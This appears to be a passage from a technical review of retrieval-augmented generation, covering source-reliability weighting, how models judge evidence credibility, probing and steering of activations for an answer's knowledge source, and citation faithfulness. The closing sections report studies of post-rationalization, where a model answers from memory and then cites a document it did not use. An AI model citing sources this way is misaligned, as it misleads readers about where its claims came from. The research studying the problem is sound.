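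2. AlignScore, the support checker that FRANQ also uses, compares each answer with the documents. If the score is below 0.1, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know".
3. The system groups answers that have the same meaning and chooses the group whose sources have the greatest total weight.

With *v*ᵢ as the weight of source *i*, the total for an answer *u* is

score(*u*) = Σ *v*ᵢ, summed over the sources that answer *u*

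To find the weights, RA-RAG first generates check questions from the documents. A document that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks, for example, leads to the question "What causes COVID-19?" The estimation then runs in a loop:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Answer all the check questions by weighted vote.
3. Estimate each source's reliability *w*ᵢ as the share of its answers that match the vote, leaving out "I don't know".
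4. Set *v*ᵢ = *Nw*ᵢ − 1, where *N* is the number of sources.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights settle or the loop reaches its limit.

*N* serves as the number of possible answers, since each source could give a different one. A source that guessed at random among *N* answers would be right 1/*N* of the time, so its weight would be zero.

In one of the researchers' examples, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* starts. Three of the six sources have no answer, and the other three disagree.

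| Source | Answer | Estimated reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2018 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| B | November 2017 | 0.89 | 4.34 |
| C | November 2018 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

A simple majority vote gives November 2018, but the weighted vote gives the correct answer, November 2017, by 4.34 to 1.48. Bayes' rule favours the same answer by about 10 to 1 if the sources err independently and each error is equally likely to be any of five wrong answers.

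Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on artificial sources. In the hardest version, some of the nine sources were right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions. The last column shows the accuracy when the system used the sources' true reliabilities.

| Unreliable sources, out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Simple majority | RA-RAG | True reliabilities |
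|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Voting can identify the good sources even when seven of the nine are bad and the nine together give an average of about 1.5 correct answers and 3.9 wrong ones per question. Each unreliable source picks at random from nine wrong answers, so the wrong votes are usually divided. If all seven gave the same wrong answer, they would be much harder to outvote.

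Asking the model once per source takes a lot of compute, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and stops when four have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account that shares breaking news. GPT-4o-mini checked their claims against the top 20 results from Google News. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, compared with 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 from fact-checkers. This is encouraging, but the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and a news search may return reports of the fact-check itself. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to do less well on specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare. It would also be slow to detect that someone had hacked a reliable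 account.

### Turning disagreement into uncertainty

A vote produces a winner even when it is close. *EvidentialRAG* instead measures how far the retrieved passages disagree and uses that measurement to decide whether to answer, explain the disagreement or abstain.

A small model, Llama 3 8B, reads each passage and assigns an amount of evidence to each candidate answer. The system converts these amounts into beliefs and an uncertainty that add up to 1, with the same arithmetic as ERA. It then combines the passages one at a time. For two passages *a* and *b*, the conflict *K* is the sum, over every pair of different answers, of *a*'s belief in one times *b*'s belief in the other. The combined uncertainty is

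*U* = *u*ₐ*u*ᵦ + 0.6*K*

where *u*ₐ and *u*ᵦ are the uncertainties of the two passages. The remaining belief goes to the answers in proportion to their support, leaving out the part that conflicts. The system answers directly if *U* is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is higher.

Suppose that a passage naming a year for the bridge gives that year a belief of 0.8 and leaves an uncertainty of 0.2.

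| Passages | *K* | *U* | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give 1907 | 0 | 0.04 | Answer |
| One gives 1907, the other 1897 | 0.64 | 0.42 | Explain the disagreement |
| Neither gives a year | 0 | 1 | Abstain |

The standard Dempster–Shafer rule, on which this method is based, discards the conflict and rescales the rest. Under that rule, the contradictory passages would have an uncertainty of only 0.11, and the system would answer directly.

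Reducing everything to *U* has drawbacks. Two weak passages that agree, each with an uncertainty of 0.65, also give 0.42, so the system would follow its instructions for disagreement when there is none. *U* also depends on the order in which the system combines the passages. If it adds another passage that gives 1907 to the contradictory pair, *U* falls to 0.22, but if it combines the two passages for 1907 first and adds the one for 1897 last, *U* is 0.47. The same three passages can therefore lead to a direct answer or an explanation.

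The researchers tested the system with Llama 3 70B on questions from the CRAG benchmark whose retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory. The strongest competing method, Corrective RAG, checks the quality of retrieved passages and tries to correct poor retrieval.

| Measure | Ordinary RAG | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an unsupported or contradicted claim | 68.4% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
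| Acknowledges and summarises the disagreement | 12.1% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| Abstains | 5.2% | 25.1% | 39.2% |

Some of the reduction in false claims probably comes from abstaining more often, but EvidentialRAG also scored higher than Corrective RAG on a combined measure of factual accuracy (47.1 versus 38.5). The effect of the thresholds is less clear. Raising them to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced abstentions to 28.4%, as expected, but also reduced false claims to 32.1%. On ordinary questions, EvidentialRAG was about as accurate as Corrective RAG.

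*EvidentialRAG* treats every passage as equally reliable, so it can report that two histories disagree but not which one to doubt. It could use RA-RAG's reliability estimates for this, for example by giving less weight to evidence from sources with poor records.

### What models treat as signs of reliability

Most systems put the documents in the context and leave the model to weigh them. In an early study of how models do this, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which side each model took.

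Adding scientific references to a paragraph or rewriting it in a more objective tone had little effect on how persuasive it was, or made it less persuasive. Adding a prefix stating that the text was about the question made it considerably more persuasive. Ignoring the references is not obviously a mistake, because a language model had just inserted them and they didn't make the claim any truer. But the prefix didn't make it any truer either. The researchers left out web addresses and publication dates, so they tested the style and relevance of the text rather than the identity of the source.

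Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of a source's identity by changing only the source label. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the models had to choose between the two values. Because the subjects were fictional, the models had no memory of the answer. The researchers measured how much the probability of each value changed when they added labels for invented sources.

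Every model preferred a value with a named source to one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the model's answers favoured the same source as its choices in 139 of 195 comparisons and the other source in 38.

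Repetition could overturn this ranking. The table shows what happened when social media users contradicted a government agency.

| Support for the social media value | Average change in preference | Preferred source |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

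Only the first two rows add a second user, but the models responded strongly to the copied table and only slightly to the extra name. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

Source labels seem to matter most when a model has little other basis for judging a claim. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' agreement with statements attributed to a person, to a language model or to nobody. The average shifts in agreement were under one percentage point, and their direction varied between models. A model could assess the content of these statements itself, unlike that of the fictional tables.

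Newer models still have trouble judging the strength of evidence from its content. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results of varying relevance to a biological hypothesis. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 usually ranked true hypotheses above false ones, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. But the mean squared error of their stated probabilities was no better than if they had answered 50% every time. They also changed their probabilities too much in response to individual results. On drug experiments, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way, and too much to broad summaries that were only indirectly related to the hypothesis.

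Igoe and colleagues improved a smaller model, Qwen3 30B, by training it to give accurate probabilities. When they left one area of biology out of the training, the model's calibration carried over to that area, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. A model may therefore be suitably cautious in a new field without having learned which evidence to trust there.

### Sources that copy one another

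Hwang and colleagues built each artificial source independently, but real websites often copy one another. Suppose RA-RAG has five sources and ten check questions. Three sources copy the same blog, which is wrong on four of the questions, while the other two are always right. With equal weights, the copies' answer wins every vote, so RA-RAG estimates their reliability as 1.0 and gives each a weight of 4. The accurate sources match the vote on only six questions, so their estimated reliability is 0.6 and each gets a weight of 2. The copies now win the four disputed votes by 12 to 4 instead of 3 to 2, and further rounds of estimation don't change the result.

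EvidentialRAG has a similar weakness, because equivalent claims reinforce each other. In the bridge example, the third passage, which lowered *U* from 0.42 to 0.22, could have been a copy of the first. The system would then switch from explaining the disagreement to giving a direct answer, even though it had no new evidence.

NATO warns about circular reporting, which can occur when several units pass on a report from a single source. Its remedies include disciplined use of other units' reports and an audit trail that lets analysts trace information. A retrieval system could likewise record where each claim first appeared and count each origin once. Removing duplicate text only partly solves the problem, because an article can repeat a claim in new words, and two articles with the same wording may be based on separate checks of the claim.

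Shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Accurate sources can agree on the correct answer without copying, but if independent sources choose their errors evenly from nine wrong answers, two that are both wrong will agree only one time in nine. This test requires some questions with known answers, because a shared error may win a vote among the sources and be mistaken for the truth.

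### When the model's memory judges the sources

A system can also prompt the model to rate a document's credibility. Hwang and colleagues object that this rating relies on the model's internal knowledge, whose gaps retrieval is meant to fill. The model may then rate an accurate report of a recent change as false, causing the system to discount it.

Memory can reasonably affect a system's trust in a source, but the system shouldn't count the same memory twice. In the earlier example, a source with an average reliability of 0.80 contradicts a memory held with 0.8 confidence. Combining the two correctly gives a confidence of 0.5 in the remembered answer. If the system first lowers the source's reliability to 0.76 because of the contradiction, and then combines this figure with the same memory, its confidence is 0.56.

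A model's memory can affect the reliability estimate even when the model isn't asked to judge credibility. In RA-RAG, the model is supposed to answer from one source at a time. When the documents were irrelevant, Llama 3 8B still gave the correct answer 26.1% of the time and an unrelated wrong answer 22.9% of the time. Without a filter, the system counts these answers for or against the source, and can count the same remembered answer as votes from several sources. Filtering with AlignScore reduced the two rates to 4.2% and 4.5%. In a test where four unreliable sources had few relevant documents, the filter raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7%, close to the 54.1% possible with the true reliabilities.

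A model may also judge a claim differently if the claim appears to be its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that identical selections received average scores of about 4.9 when labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labelled as another's. Their true origin made almost no difference. A model asked to compare "your answer" with "the document's answer" may therefore favour its memory because of the wording.

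To avoid this circularity, a system needs a test of reliability that doesn't depend on the model's memory, such as a source's record on claims that people have checked against original documents. Restricting retrieval to approved sources moves that checking to an earlier stage. However, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that a curated collection can't cover every question, while the open web covers almost any question with sources of uneven quality.

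## Do a model's internal activations show which source it used?

A model's activations might show whether it used a document or its own memory, because copying a name from a passage and recalling it from the weights may involve different computations. The output doesn't show which one the model used when both give the same answer. A source's record can help a system decide whether to trust a document, but it doesn't show whether the model used the document.

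### Probing and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) that every layer adds to. Researchers can record this vector, *h*, at any layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the offset *b* to labelled examples, such as answers known to come from a document or from memory, and then test the probe on new examples.

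Steering changes the activations to see what happens to the answer. In the simplest method, researchers average the vectors from two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other to get a direction *v*. While the model is running, they add a multiple of it:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

If steering with a positive α produces more answers from memory and a negative α produces more from the document, the direction can control the choice. Neither probing nor steering shows how the model normally chooses, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and steering can push activations to values that don't occur in ordinary use.

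### AttriWiki

To train a probe for an answer's source, researchers need answers whose source they know. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset called AttriWiki in which only one source can supply the answer. They started from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o mini picks up to three names from a passage, leaving out numbers, dates and names that resemble the page's title.
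2. The researchers ask the model under study for each name in three ways, without the passage. If it succeeds even once, the name counts as known.
3. If the name is known, GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to use its memory. If the name is unknown, it stays in the passage and GPT-4o mini removes a different one, so that both kinds of passage have gone through the same editing.
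4. GPT-4o mini adds an unfinished sentence, such as "The [description] is called ...", and the model completes it.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples each for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Brink and colleagues recorded activations at the first token the model generated and at the last token of the name. They trained three probes on these activations, splitting the data so that no article had examples in both the training and test sets. The table shows the range of macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for "memory" and "passage") across the three models.

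| Probe | First generated token | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, final layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Linear, weighted average of all layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Small neural network, weighted average of all layers | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65–0.68. They did better than chance because passages about well-known facts use more general words, such as "countries" and "nationalities". The activations evidently contain much more information than this difference in vocabulary provides.

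The linear probe that averages all layers also worked on other datasets without further training. It classified 92–99.6% of answers correctly on SQuAD, where a passage contained an answer the model couldn't give from memory, and 95.5–99.6% on WebQuestions, which has no passages. A probe that only detected whether there was a passage could do equally well on both datasets. Brink and colleagues therefore added irrelevant passages to questions the models could answer from memory, and the probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory.

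Probes could rely on another shortcut in AttriWiki, because the answer is always visible in the "passage" examples and never in the "memory" examples. To test this, the researchers put the right answer into an unrelated passage. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and the small neural network's fell to 0.541, which is close to chance. The linear probe seems less dependent on the shortcut, but its exact score is hard to interpret because the model may actually have copied the answer from the unrelated passage.

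When memory and a relevant passage could both supply the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage, so it was not just detecting whether the model knew the fact. But these cases have no correct label, and a probe that only detected whether the answer appeared in the passage would give much the same result. An experimenter could check which source the model used by altering the passage, or by replacing the model's cached activations for it with those for a different passage.

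The probe's output also helps predict errors. When a question required memory, the error rate was up to about 70% higher if the probe indicated the irrelevant passage as the source than if it indicated memory. When a question required the passage, the error rate was about 30% higher if the probe indicated memory. These increases are relative, so a 70% increase would raise an error rate of 20% to 34%. Many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source, because a model can misremember a fact or misread a passage.

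### Probes trained on conflicts

Earlier probes were trained on contradictions between the prompt and the model's memory. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and asked them to complete a sentence about the same fact. They labelled an answer "context" if it matched the false statement and "memory" if it matched the model's closed-book answer, and discarded the rest. The best probe was right 87% of the time on kinds of fact it hadn't trained on. A probe on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the contradiction, did no better than chance.

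Brink and colleagues object that using such labels confuses where an answer came from with how the model settled the conflict. A model may give a memory answer because the fact was very familiar or because the false statement was absurd, and a probe could learn to detect either of these instead of the source. The wording of the question can also affect how often a model answers from memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with false statements about capital cities and other facts. In Qwen3 14B, switching from a question-and-answer format to "Of course, the capital of ... is" changed the rate of memory answers by as much as 95 percentage points.

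On the kind of test that Tighidet and colleagues used, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.771 for Llama, compared with 0.640 for a probe trained on conflicts. The scores were 0.806 and 0.745 for Mistral, and 0.793 and 0.757 for Qwen2.5. The AttriWiki probe was trained without any conflicts, so some of what it learned applies to them anyway. However, it also uses a later token and combines all the layers, so its advantage may not come entirely from the training data.

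In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to detect whether a passage contradicted the memory of Llama 3 8B, and another to predict which answer the model would give. The first probe was most accurate at layer 14, at about 90%, while the second improved until layer 16. They conclude that the model detects the conflict before it chooses a source. This is plausible, but the passages in their main test had swapped names, which often makes a passage incoherent. The first probe may therefore have detected incoherence rather than a contradiction with memory.

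Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied the case where a document overlaps with the model's memory. They recorded a model's activations with and without the document and used the difference to predict whether the document was in the training data. Across nine models, the AUROC was 0.71–0.95, compared with 0.55–0.60 for the best methods based on the probability of the text. They stress that this doesn't establish which source an answer used, since a model can read a document it has trained on. The labels are also doubtful, because the "unseen" passages date from after February 2018, and models released in 2023 or later may well have trained on many of them.

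### Attention heads that switch roles

Instead of training probes, some researchers study attention heads, which carry information between tokens. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) identified "memory heads", which recall a fact from the weights, and "context heads", which copy an answer from the prompt. The prompts made statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. Across eight models, disabling selected context heads raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and disabling selected memory heads raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

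Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles of attention heads depend on the prompt, so which heads are active may not show which source a model is using. They ranked heads in Gemma 2B by their effect on conflicts created by a single false sentence, then tested the top four with a longer, coherent passage supporting the same kind of falsehood. Two of the four had the opposite effect with the longer passage. Disabling one of these raised the probability of the context's answer by 13 percentage points in the short conflicts but lowered it by 17 points in the long ones.

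Interventions can also partly cancel each other out. With the coherent passages, the memory answer had a probability of 0.03. Disabling the most effective head raised it to 0.12 and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues explain that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so changing one head can change what a later one does. Jin and colleagues tested their method on longer documents, but a method can strongly control the output even if some heads change roles.

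### Do models use an authority signal?

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) varies only how credible a claim sounds. One prompt states "The grass is definitely purple", while another calls the same claim an unverified rumour. This is close to an experiment that could separate doubt about a source from a fixed tendency to follow or ignore documents.

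They estimated the direction from prompts with true claims, subtracting the average activations for low-authority versions from the average for high-authority versions. These claims didn't conflict with the model's memory, so the direction could not simply encode whether the answer followed the claim or the memory. When they then used false claims in Qwen2.5 7B, adding four times the direction to the activations for low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 14% to 76%.

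To find out whether the model uses this signal without such a push, Shih and colleagues exchanged values that occur naturally. If *s* is the direction scaled to length 1, each prompt has an authority value *z* = *s* · *h*. They gave each low-authority prompt the value from its high-authority twin, and the reverse, at eight layers:

*h*′ = *h* + (*z* from the twin − *z*) × *s*

The exchange closed 68% of the gap between high and low authority in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, while random directions had almost no effect. These percentages add the changes in both kinds of prompt. For example, if a model followed 90% of high-authority claims and 10% of low-authority ones, closing 68% of the gap could mean that the rates moved to 63% and 37%. If authority acted entirely through the exchanged values, the two rates would swap and the total would be 200%. Each exchange therefore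 reproduces only about 15–34% of the effect of authority on average. The evidence is weaker outside Qwen. Compared with the strongest control in one demanding set of control directions, the effect was 1.2 times as large in Llama and only marginally larger in OLMo.

Directions learned from one task did not carry over well to the other. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap, while one learned from colour questions closed 9%. On colour questions, the colour direction closed 74% and the materials direction closed 21%. But when the researchers took authority values from colour prompts and inserted them along the materials direction, this closed 68% of the gap. Average values worked about as well as values from individual prompts. The model may therefore use similar values for high and low authority in both tasks, but along different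 directions.

A probe can be accurate without showing that the model uses the signal it detects. In a further test with facts about US states and countries, Shih and colleagues found that a direction from one subject identified high-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.995–1.000. Yet exchanging values along that direction at any single layer had almost no effect on the answers, with a maximum of 0.038. The answers therefore did not depend much on the signal at any one layer where the probe could read it, though exchanges at several layers might have had a larger effect.

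### A steering direction that generalises

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about transfer. They compared a model's activations on a question alone with its activations on the same question after a false passage, using questions it answered correctly without the passage and wrongly with it. The difference between the average activations gave them a direction, which they added at one layer.

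Steering towards memory raised the share of memory answers on a name-swapping dataset from 33.7% to 56.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B. Without refitting, Llama's direction raised the share from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, another set of conflicts, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. On more complex tasks, steering Llama towards the context raised its score from 62% to 82% on a retrieval test with deliberately false documents, from 43.2% to 45.4% on a test of long conversations, and from 33.6% to 35.0% on a test of following instructions.

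The two studies used different designs, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Shih and colleagues | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the prompts | How credible a claim sounds | Whether there is a false passage |
| Conflict when estimating the direction | No | Yes |
| Main test of transfer | Exchange natural values at eight layers | Add a chosen multiple at one layer |
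| Result | The direction transfers poorly | The direction transfers, with gains of very different sizes |

Lou and colleagues' direction may largely represent the presence of a passage. They tested this with two other directions, found by comparing the question alone with the question plus either a passage that agreed with the model or an irrelevant one. On ParaConflict, the conflict direction raised the share of answers from memory from 15.9% to 86.5%, while the other two raised it to 72.6% and 74.0%. About 80% of the effect therefore does not depend on a conflict. The researchers emphasise the remainder, which is fairly consistent across datasets, as evidence of something more specific than sensitivity to context. But a general tendency to use the prompt would also explain why the direction helps with following instructions, a task that has little to do with judging a source.

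Steering can introduce errors when the model is already right. On questions from one dataset that Llama answered perfectly without a passage, steering towards memory lowered accuracy from 100% to 80.8%. Lou and colleagues therefore describe the direction as a useful control rather than a complete account of how models choose. A single direction also treats reliance on memory and reliance on the passage as a trade-off, although an answer may draw on both. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) uses two dimensions to analyse their contributions.

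### Can activations reveal the doubt itself?

Identifying an answer's source is different from measuring how much the model doubts that source. Suppose a model takes a bridge's opening date from a local history. A perfect source probe would indicate "passage" even if the date was misprinted or the model had reason to distrust the history. Shih and colleagues' authority signal is closer to a measure of source doubt, but it reflects how a prompt presents a claim, and a false claim can sound authoritative.

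Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, looked for signs that models assess the quality of evidence. They showed models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as customer retention. One source described a sound method but reported an impossible result, a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a rate of 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide. When asked to review this claim alone, each of the six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

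In the conversation, the models mostly treated the impossible statistics as real. Averaged over three subjects, these statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the source "significant weight". It estimated 52–55%, close to that source's 49% and far from the other sources' average of about 82%.

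Pradhan and Goley then trained probes on Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, using one subject for training and another for testing. In the conversation, a probe for whether the method sounded legitimate had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92, while a probe for whether the figures were possible had 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. When the models saw the claim alone, the figures probe averaged 0.87 and 0.88, although these averages count a consistently reversed ranking as a success. The activations in the conversation therefore clearly reflected how rigorous a source looked, but the probes could no longer detect whether its numbers made sense.

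When a prompt told the models to check the statistics, some trusted the impossible figures less, but they also trusted valid figures less. The prompt therefore didn't restore the distinction between the two, and more doubt about sources is useful only if it applies mainly to bad ones.

A document's relevance to the question may be easier to detect. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) reports that linear probes can read a document's relevance from activations, and that probes trained in one language often work in another, though less well than probes trained in the same language. Such probes could help a system reject irrelevant documents, such as a history of the wrong bridge, but not relevant documents that contain misprints.

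A model's activations can show doubt about its memory when that memory contains a contradiction. *Where Knowledge Collides* trained GPT-2 XL on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two conflicting entries, such as different universities. A second copy of the model saw only one entry for each person. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. The entropy of these predictions fell in both models until layer 40 of 48, then rose in the model trained on conflicting entries and kept falling towards zero in the other. Because the rise comes so late, the model's output probabilities should also show it, so probing the activations may add little. A false memory that no other memory contradicts would not produce this rise.

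Other work uses activations to estimate confidence in the answer as a whole. *LLM Microscope* (2025) predicts whether an answer is correct with about 75% accuracy from the activations at its first token. It also uses a measure based on the model's internals to estimate whether the supplied context is correct and relevant. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes on a forecasting model gave better calibrated confidence estimates than the probabilities the model stated. These results suggest that activations contain information about doubt that is missing from the model's output, but overall confidence doesn't show whether the doubt comes from the document or the model's memory. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* measures reliance on context, comprehension of it and honesty, but uses them to estimate the answer's total uncertainty rather than to divide it between sources.

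Shin and colleagues' method, ERA, reads a model's activations with and without the documents. It comes closest to estimating both kinds of doubt, but it doesn't separate false documents from irrelevant ones. To isolate doubt about the source, researchers could combine ERA with Shih and colleagues' design, keeping the question and the claim fixed while changing the evidence about the source. They would also need to check that the probe tracks the source's actual reliability rather than its confident wording.

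## Does a citation show that the cited document was used?

Many systems add citations to their answers, such as a "[1]" after a sentence, so that readers can check the documents. Readers may also take the number to mean that the model got its information from document 1. But a faithful citation needs both support and use. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, also require that the system retrieved the cited document. They call a citation correct but unfaithful if the document supports the statement but had no effect on it. (FRANQ's "faithful" claims need only support.)

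### Post-rationalization

Wallat and colleagues say that a model post-rationalizes when it answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. Their example pairs a question about the capital of Germany with two documents. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 states only that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" in every row of the table.

| How the model reached its answer and citation | Citation | Correct? | Faithful? |
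|---|---|---|---|
| It took the answer from document 1 | [1] | Yes | Yes |
| It remembered the answer and found a document that agrees | [1] | Yes | No |
| It remembered the answer and found a document containing "Berlin" | [2] | No | No |

A reader who opens document 2 will see that it doesn't support the answer, but the two citations of document 1 look identical. Some systems post-rationalize by design, because they write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. A model that has the documents before it answers could either base its answer on them or post-rationalize.

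Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages each. When the model cited a passage for a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", they added that phrase to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports no claim, so they took a citation of the altered passage as a sign that the model was matching words.

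| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise these results as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. That figure is the share of tests in which the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it isn't a rate for ordinary citations. It counts only the tests in which the original phrase appeared again in the new answer, which happened 63–70% of the time. The 12% for random passages, for instance, is 116 citations in 936 such tests, out of 1,344 in total.

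### Adding a control

The experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same passages without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, included one when they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B. They told the model to answer only from five numbered passages and to end each sentence with exactly one citation. They then took the four consecutive words with the most characters from each sentence of the answer and added them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.

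In one test, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

To find out how much of this the added words caused, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

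attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added)

In the main test, the control rate must be zero because taking the words out restores the original prompt. The model always chooses the most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. The attributable rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The reason for RAGTruth's lower rate is unclear, because it uses web text other than the Wikipedia passages in the first three sets and also has longer answers.

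The control matters much more when the model had already cited the altered passage for another sentence. When the researchers counted a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer, the raw rate was 79–90%, but the control rate was 100% because they had chosen passages that the original answer cited. The added words therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, so the high raw rate isn't evidence of frequent post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the added words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, although three of the four question sets had too few cases for a precise estimate.

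Wallat and colleagues describe checking for citations of the particular phrase, so this does not necessarily make their 55% an artefact. Their decision to count only answers where the phrase reappears is more doubtful. Khan and Bhuyan found that their four words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even when they had added nothing, since a model asked the same question tends to repeat itself.

Khan and Bhuyan show that adding four words to a passage can move about one citation in seven on two of the three Wikipedia sets. This does not establish their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. Nobody adds such words to ordinary passages, so fewer ordinary citations may go wrong in this way. But a citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful, because the model may have remembered the answer and then picked a passage that supports it.

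### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, also steps in its search. The table shows the attributable rate for each agent.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
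| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was significantly better than the original model, and the only significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement. The result is still plausible, because an agent that answers correctly gets the full reward even if it cites the wrong passage.

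The agents were also working in an unfamiliar format, because the researchers turned off their searches and gave every model the same passages. This makes the comparison fair, but the results may not reflect how the agents cite when they search for themselves. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions and the original model declined 37%, so the two models' rates cover somewhat different sets of questions.

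### What a moved citation shows

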